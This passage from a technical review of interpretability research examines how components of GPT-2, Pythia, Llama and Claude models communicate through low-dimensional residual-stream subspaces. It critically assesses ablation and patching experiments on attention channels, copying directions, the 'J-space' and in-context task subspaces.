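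Franco and Crovella used the signals to trace which earlier heads had caused a later head to attend to a token. For each later head, they measured how much every earlier head had written into the signal's subspace and kept the smallest set of heads that supplied 70 per cent of the total. They then repeated the procedure for those heads. When they used all 64 components for the name-movers 9.9 and 10.0, many unrelated heads appeared to contribute. When they used only the signal, the inhibition head 8.6 stood out for both.

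Keeping only the most frequent connections left 21 heads in the trace. Eleven of them are among the 16 heads of the known circuit that could have appeared. Some of the other ten may be mistakes, and some may be new discoveries. Head 2.8, for example, attends to the verb and feeds both the previous-token head 4.11 and the inhibition head 8.6.

To test a connection, Franco and Crovella subtracted the part of the writer's output that lay in the reader's signal subspace. They removed it either from the stream, where the change could affect every later component, or only from the reader's input. The second version works like path patching restricted to one subspace, so it tests a single channel. As a control, they repeated the subtraction with the same number of the reader's other singular components.

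Almost all the removals tested lowered the model's logit difference, and adding the same signal a second time raised it. The edits were very small, generally keeping the stream's cosine with its original value above 0.999 and typically changing its length by less than 1 per cent. In one exception, removing signals only from the input of name-mover head 9.6 lowered the head's attention score, as expected, but improved the model's performance. A channel between two heads can therefore work without helping the model give the right answer.

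The name-mover head 9.9 uses about a dozen components of its QK matrix across prompts, while Merullo and colleagues found a single component of the OV matrix for each inhibition head. These findings are compatible because a vector along one output direction of an inhibition head can have a part along many of the singular directions of 9.9's QK matrix.

The method from 2024 explains a high attention score, but whether a head attends to a token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens. In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, Franco and Crovella (2025) therefore study cases where a head attends from one token to another. They look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace, such that the head would not have attended to the second token if those components had not written to that subspace.

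Their method replaces the softmax with a linear quantity, relative attention, which is the chosen token's score minus the average score of the other tokens. If the chosen token scores 6 and the others score 1, 2 and 3, its relative attention is 4. Because relative attention is linear, the method can divide it exactly among the singular components and then among the earlier writers. Franco and Crovella note in the paper's poster, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, that relative attention is positive whenever a token receives more than an equal share of the attention.

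The converse does not hold. If the chosen token scores 3 and two others score 5 and −10, its relative attention is 5.5, although the head attends mostly to the token that scores 5. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) improves on this method by measuring causes directly on the attention after the softmax. It also determines the signal's subspace and its writers together, as pairs. According to the paper, the resulting circuits are much less noisy, and a short phrase can often describe what a signal means.

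The 2025 work extends the evidence to Gemma-2 2B, a model with about 21 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Franco and Crovella again found small subspaces and report that intervening on the signals affects performance. They also found signals that produce attention sinks. On indirect-object prompts, these signals act through the token the head attends to in GPT-2 and the token it attends from in Gemma-2 2B. Their abstract describes a surprising degree of coordination across heads, which would be hard to explain if every pair of heads had its own channel.

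## Subspaces used by many components at once

Many heads could coordinate by writing to and reading from the same directions. A shared subspace has many writers, many readers or both, unlike a private channel, which connects one writer to one reader. The bridge subspace between previous-token heads and induction heads is a shared subspace of moderate size.

In the weights, a shared subspace appears as many pairs of components scoring high along the same directions. The output direction of a writer with a private channel scores high with one reader and no higher than a random direction with the others.

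Private channels and shared subspaces also respond differently to ablation. Removing a private channel from the whole stream has about the same effect as removing it only from one reader's input, whereas removing a shared subspace from the whole stream does much more damage than removing it from one reader's input, usually to several behaviours at once. A large effect from ablating the whole stream therefore does not show which components depend on the subspace.

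### Reader-writer PCA

Wang used the weights of whole models to look for shared directions. For a unit vector $v$ and a matrix $X$ whose columns lie in the stream, the squared composition score is

$$C^2(X, v) = \frac{\|X^T v\|^2}{\|X\|_F^2},$$

which is the share of the matrix's total squared strength that lies along $v$. Wang adds up these shares over the query, key, value and output matrices of every head, the embeddings and the unembedding. The sum equals $v^T S v$, where

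$$S = \sum_X \frac{XX^T}{\mathrm{tr}(XX^T)}.$$

Dividing by the trace gives every matrix the same total weight, whatever its size. The eigenvectors of $S$ with the largest eigenvalues are the directions with the most weight across all the matrices. Wang calls the method reader-writer PCA, because principal component analysis (PCA) similarly finds the directions in which activations vary most.

The method cannot find private channels, which are directions that only one writer and one reader use. If each of GPT-2 small's 576 head matrices used its 64 dimensions equally, it would give 1/64 of a vote to any direction in its subspace. A private channel would then receive about 0.03 votes, while the average direction receives 0.75, as much as if 48 matrices used it. The sum also doesn't distinguish reading from writing, so a direction that many heads read but few write to can still rank high.

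The eigenvalues in GPT-2 small decline smoothly, with no obvious place to stop. Wang takes the first ten eigenvectors and keeps the two with the highest ratio

$$\frac{C^2(\Pi, v)}{C^2(W_E, v)},$$

where $\Pi$ is a matrix of position vectors and $W_E$ is the token embedding. The reasoning is that induction depends on finding the right position, and that deleting directions full of token content would harm every prediction.

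In GPT-2, $\Pi$ is the learned position embedding, so the method uses only the model's weights. The Pythia models use rotary encoding and have no such matrix, so Wang estimates $\Pi$ from activations by running the model on 32 sequences of random tokens. Each column of $\Pi$ is the average residual stream vector at one position in the middle layer, minus the overall average. On Pythia-160m, using anywhere from 4 to 128 sequences gave the same two directions.

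### Deleting two directions

Wang then removed the two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding, and repeated the copying test on random tokens. The table compares this with removing other pairs of directions: the top two from PCA on activations, the two outlier dimensions with the largest typical values, the two strongest directions of $\Pi$, and random pairs. Each cell gives the share of copying lost, then the rise in loss (in nats) on ordinary text.

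| Directions deleted | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 large | Pythia-160m | Pythia-2.8B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reader-writer PCA | 92.3%, 1.6 | 82.5%, 3.4 | 81.8%, 1.3 | 95.8%, 8.1 | 85.9%, 9.7 | 89.5%, 8.6 |
| Activation PCA | 87.4%, 7.0 | 88.5%, 7.7 | 86.6%, 3.4 | 42.0%, 3.8 | 78.0%, 7.2 | 84.5%, 8.2 |
| Outlier dimensions | 57.5%, 4.2 | 71.2%, 5.1 | −19.0%, 1.8 | 35.4%, 2.4 | 83.5%, 6.9 | 36.5%, 8.4 |
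| Position directions | 31.3%, 0.4 | 2.3%, 0.1 | 2.0%, 0.0 | 32.1%, 4.2 | 87.9%, 6.5 | 68.1%, 9.3 |
| Random | 0.2%, 0.1 | 1.3%, 0.1 | 0.1%, 0.0 | 3.0%, 0.2 | 0.2%, 0.0 | 0.2%, 0.0 |

Reader-writer PCA is the only method that removes more than 80 per cent of copying in all six models. Wang concludes that the two directions carry the models' ability to copy from context. However, activation PCA reduces copying more in GPT-2 medium and large, and the position directions reduce it slightly more in Pythia-2.8B.

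The increase in loss on ordinary text is a more serious problem. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, and the Pythia vocabulary is about the same size. If a Pythia model normally has a loss of 2 or 3 nats on text, adding 8 to 10 nats makes it about as bad as uniform guessing, or worse. A model with a loss that high cannot copy, whatever the deleted directions normally do.

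The copying measure can also mislead, because a higher loss on the first block of tokens raises it. Deleting the outlier dimensions of GPT-2 large seems to improve copying by 19 per cent, but only because the loss on the first block rises from 12.54 to 15.08. The loss on the repeat also rises slightly, from 0.26 to 0.46.

The separate losses on the two blocks support Wang's claim for GPT-2 but not for Pythia. In GPT-2 small, the deletion raises the loss on the repeat from 0.25 to 11.89, but on the first block only from 12.56 to 12.84. Activation PCA raises the first-block loss to 18.40, which Wang attributes partly to general damage. By the same standard, reader-writer PCA does more general damage than activation PCA in all three Pythia models, raising first-block loss by 2.8 to 4.0 nats, compared with 1.0 to 1.4.

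The deletion also sets the stream's component in the plane to zero rather than to its average, which can do damage by itself. This matters most for Pythia-6.9B, where one direction in the deleted plane has a cosine of 0.84 with the plane of the two outlier dimensions. Part of the damage there may come from removing a very large vector that is much the same on every input. The random pairs do not control for this, because Wang did not match them to the deleted plane by how much their removal changes the stream.

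Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because deleting two random directions destroyed 60 to 98 per cent of its copying. In the Pythia models, Wang also deleted three and four directions. Compared with deleting two, this removed more copying only in Pythia-2.8B and always harmed performance on ordinary text more. Wang therefore calls two the minimal effective number, although this check didn't include deleting just one.

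The GPT-2 result holds up best against these objections. Deleting two directions out of 768 to 1,280 raises the loss on repeated tokens by 10 to 12 nats and the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 3.4. So copying depends on these directions much more than ordinary prediction does, though they clearly serve other purposes too. Removing the 30-head group from GPT-2 small was more selective. It impaired copying slightly more than deleting the two directions did, but raised the loss on ordinary text only about a third as much.

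The effect on copying also depends on which directions are removed. In Pythia-160m, removing the two eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues reduced copying by only 46 per cent, about half as much as removing the two chosen by the position ratio. In GPT-2, removing only the strongest position directions had little effect. Two dimensions are unlikely to carry the identity of the token to copy, but they may carry something that many heads need to attend to the right position. One could test this by replacing the part of the residual stream in these two dimensions with its average, first for all model components and then only for the queries or keys of the induction heads.

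### Directions for words the model could produce

A subspace can also be shared because many computations need the same kind of content. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for such content in Anthropic's Claude models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. They borrow the term "global workspace" from a neuroscience theory in which information becomes available to many brain processes once it enters a common store.

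They began by measuring how a small change to the stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final stream at the same position and all later ones. Averaged over positions and 1,000 prompts, this gives one matrix per layer,

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial x_j^{L}}{\partial x_i^{\ell}}\right], \qquad j \ge i,$$

where $L$ is the last layer. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ is a direction for one vocabulary token. Writing along it makes the model more likely, on average, to produce that token now or later. Unlike $W_U$ alone, $W_U J_\ell$ includes the average effect through all the components in between.

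There are more tokens than dimensions, so these vectors can span the whole stream. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of all sums of positive multiples of a few token vectors, usually at most 25. This set is not a linear subspace. For example, if three vectors in a plane point 120 degrees apart and only one may be active at a time, the allowed points form three rays, although the vectors span the plane. No fixed projection can remove such a set, so experimenters must choose which vectors to remove at each position.

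About 25 token vectors are typically active at once from roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the model's depth. They account for less than 10 per cent of the residual stream's variance. In earlier layers the method finds little meaningful content, and in the last layers the active vectors mostly correspond to the next token.

### Whether many components use the J-space

Gurnee and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that many components use the same subspaces. They first fed single token vectors into the next MLP layer and measured the size of its output. In the middle layers, the output was up to about ten times as large as for random directions. The output directions of neurons in the preceding layer produced no larger an output than random directions did.

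This measurement is approximate, as they acknowledge, because an MLP's response also depends on what else is in the stream. It also partly depends on how they chose the vectors. They selected directions that strongly affect the output through later layers, so later layers should respond to them more than to random directions. In a further analysis of individual neurons, which is more relevant to sharing, directions aligned with the J-space connected to neurons more broadly and more strongly than other directions did.

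Attention heads provide the second kind of evidence. Some heads amplify token vectors and copy them faithfully, so that the vector for "France" comes out of the OV matrix closer to "France" than to the other tokens. Gurnee and colleagues selected the top 1 per cent of heads on these two criteria. These heads scored much higher than the best heads for a randomly rotated copy of the same vectors, so the angles between the vectors alone do not explain the result.

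Removing these heads changed what the J-space contained. In the most affected layers, 67 per cent of the 25 highest-ranked tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86 per cent after removing random heads from the same layers. The most likely next token changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for the random heads. In another test, the researchers added a token vector at the user's message and asked the model whether it detected an implanted thought. The model named the right concept 54 per cent of the time with these heads and 9 per cent without them, while removing random heads did not lower the rate.

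The third test is the most direct because it makes one change to the stream and measures the effect on several computations that might read the same vector. It exchanges the strengths of two token vectors and leaves the rest of the stream unchanged. For example, if the stream contains 3 times the vector for "France" and 0.5 times the one for "China", it will contain 0.5 times the "France" vector and 3 times the "China" vector after the exchange. If different computations read the same vector, one exchange should change the answers to questions about the country's capital, language and continent. Exchanging France and China changed all three answers.

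Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, the exchange produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling its strength raised this to 101. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, whose token vectors were only weakly active beforehand. The model may store small numbers in directions that don't match their token vectors, or handle them outside the J-space.

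### What the J-space does and does not control

The same kind of exchange can change an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing the intermediate "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, exchanges succeeded in 70 per cent of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

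The token vector for "spider" might already contain some of the direction for "8", in which case the exchange would just insert a new answer. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also exchanged the answers directly. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect earlier than exchanging the answers, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the intermediate concepts to compute the answer.

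The researchers also tested whether the J-space matters more than other directions that represent the same concept. They estimated a direction for each intermediate concept from activations, without using token vectors, and split it into a part in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part usually accounted for 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials, compared with 28 per cent for the remainder. When the researchers also held the concept's J-space component at its original value, swapping the remainder changed the answer in only 6 per cent of trials. Most of the remainder's effect therefore came from later layers writing the concept back into the J-space.

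Some computations don't read a concept from the shared subspace. When a model was processing a Spanish passage, replacing its vector for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed its answer if the task was to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But if the task was to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish. The "Spanish" vector was active in both tasks, so a vector being active doesn't show that the current task uses it. Writing Spanish must depend on information elsewhere in the residual stream.

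Removing the ten strongest token vectors at each position, while sparing tokens the model was already likely to produce next, had a similarly uneven effect. When the researchers did this over the widest range of layers, accuracy on questions with an unspoken intermediate step fell almost to zero, but performance on multiple-choice knowledge questions and sentiment classification hardly changed. The effect was much more selective than that of Wang's deletion in the Pythia models, and it is good evidence that only some kinds of computation share the J-space.

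Token vectors can represent only concepts that have a single-token name, and Gurnee and colleagues think these vectors capture only part of the shared content. Most of the interventions change a vector at many positions and layers at once, so although they show that a class of computations depends on the J-space, they do not identify the individual components that write to it or read from it.

### A subspace for the task in a prompt

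Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, looked for a fixed subspace that the model uses to represent which task a set of examples illustrates. Their prompts give Llama-3-8B twelve examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a new query. In the corrupted prompts, the examples don't share a single relation.

They collected the stream vectors at the query token in layer 30 for 34 relations and computed their covariance with a matrix of training targets. They kept the fewest singular directions that account for 98 per cent of the total squared strength, which gave 68 to 73 dimensions out of 4,096. To test the subspace, they patched it from the run with good examples into the run with corrupted ones.

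| Part of the stream replaced | Dimensions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% |
| Concept subspace | 73 | 60.5% |
| Everything else | 4,023 | 40.0% |
| Whole stream | 4,096 | 65.5% |

With good examples and no patch, accuracy was 66.0 per cent, so patching the subspace recovered 78.8 per cent of the difference. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions alone recovered nothing, but they still contribute in combination with the subspace, since replacing the whole stream recovered 98.1 per cent.

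In another experiment, Tang and colleagues inserted the component from a prompt with a different relation, and the model gave the answer for the inserted relation in 58.8 per cent of cases. With subspaces of the same number of dimensions, the rate was 2.3 per cent for random subspaces and 3.3 per cent for subspaces from unrelated tasks, close to the 2.5 per cent without any patch. The paper reports the same general pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and on a translation task.

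These controls show that the directions matter, but not that they represent the relation. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so by layer 30 the model may already have computed the answer. The main patch uses the same query in both runs, so a subspace that held only the answer would also restore accuracy. The exchange between relations has the same ambiguity if both prompts ask about the same entity, because the inserted component could contain the answer "Paris" rather than the relation "name the capital".

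Patching between different queries could distinguish the two explanations. Suppose the component is taken from a prompt about the capital of France and patched into a prompt about Japan. The model should output "Tokyo" if the subspace represents the relation and "Paris" if it represents the answer.

It is also unclear how many components use this subspace. Patching the query token's whole stream vector had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14, and the effect rose steeply only after layer 21. Few components remain to read the stream after layer 30, and the experiments did not identify which of them respond to the subspace or which earlier components write to it. Tang and colleagues say their results do not imply that the full circuit is low-dimensional.

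Their method requires a label for the relation each prompt illustrates, and the J-space depends on the model's vocabulary. Huang and Hahn (2025) instead split activations into subspaces without labels and look for connections between those subspaces in the weights. This could reveal shared variables that nobody thought to look for. The connections would still be virtual weights, so researchers would have to test whether the model uses them on ordinary inputs.
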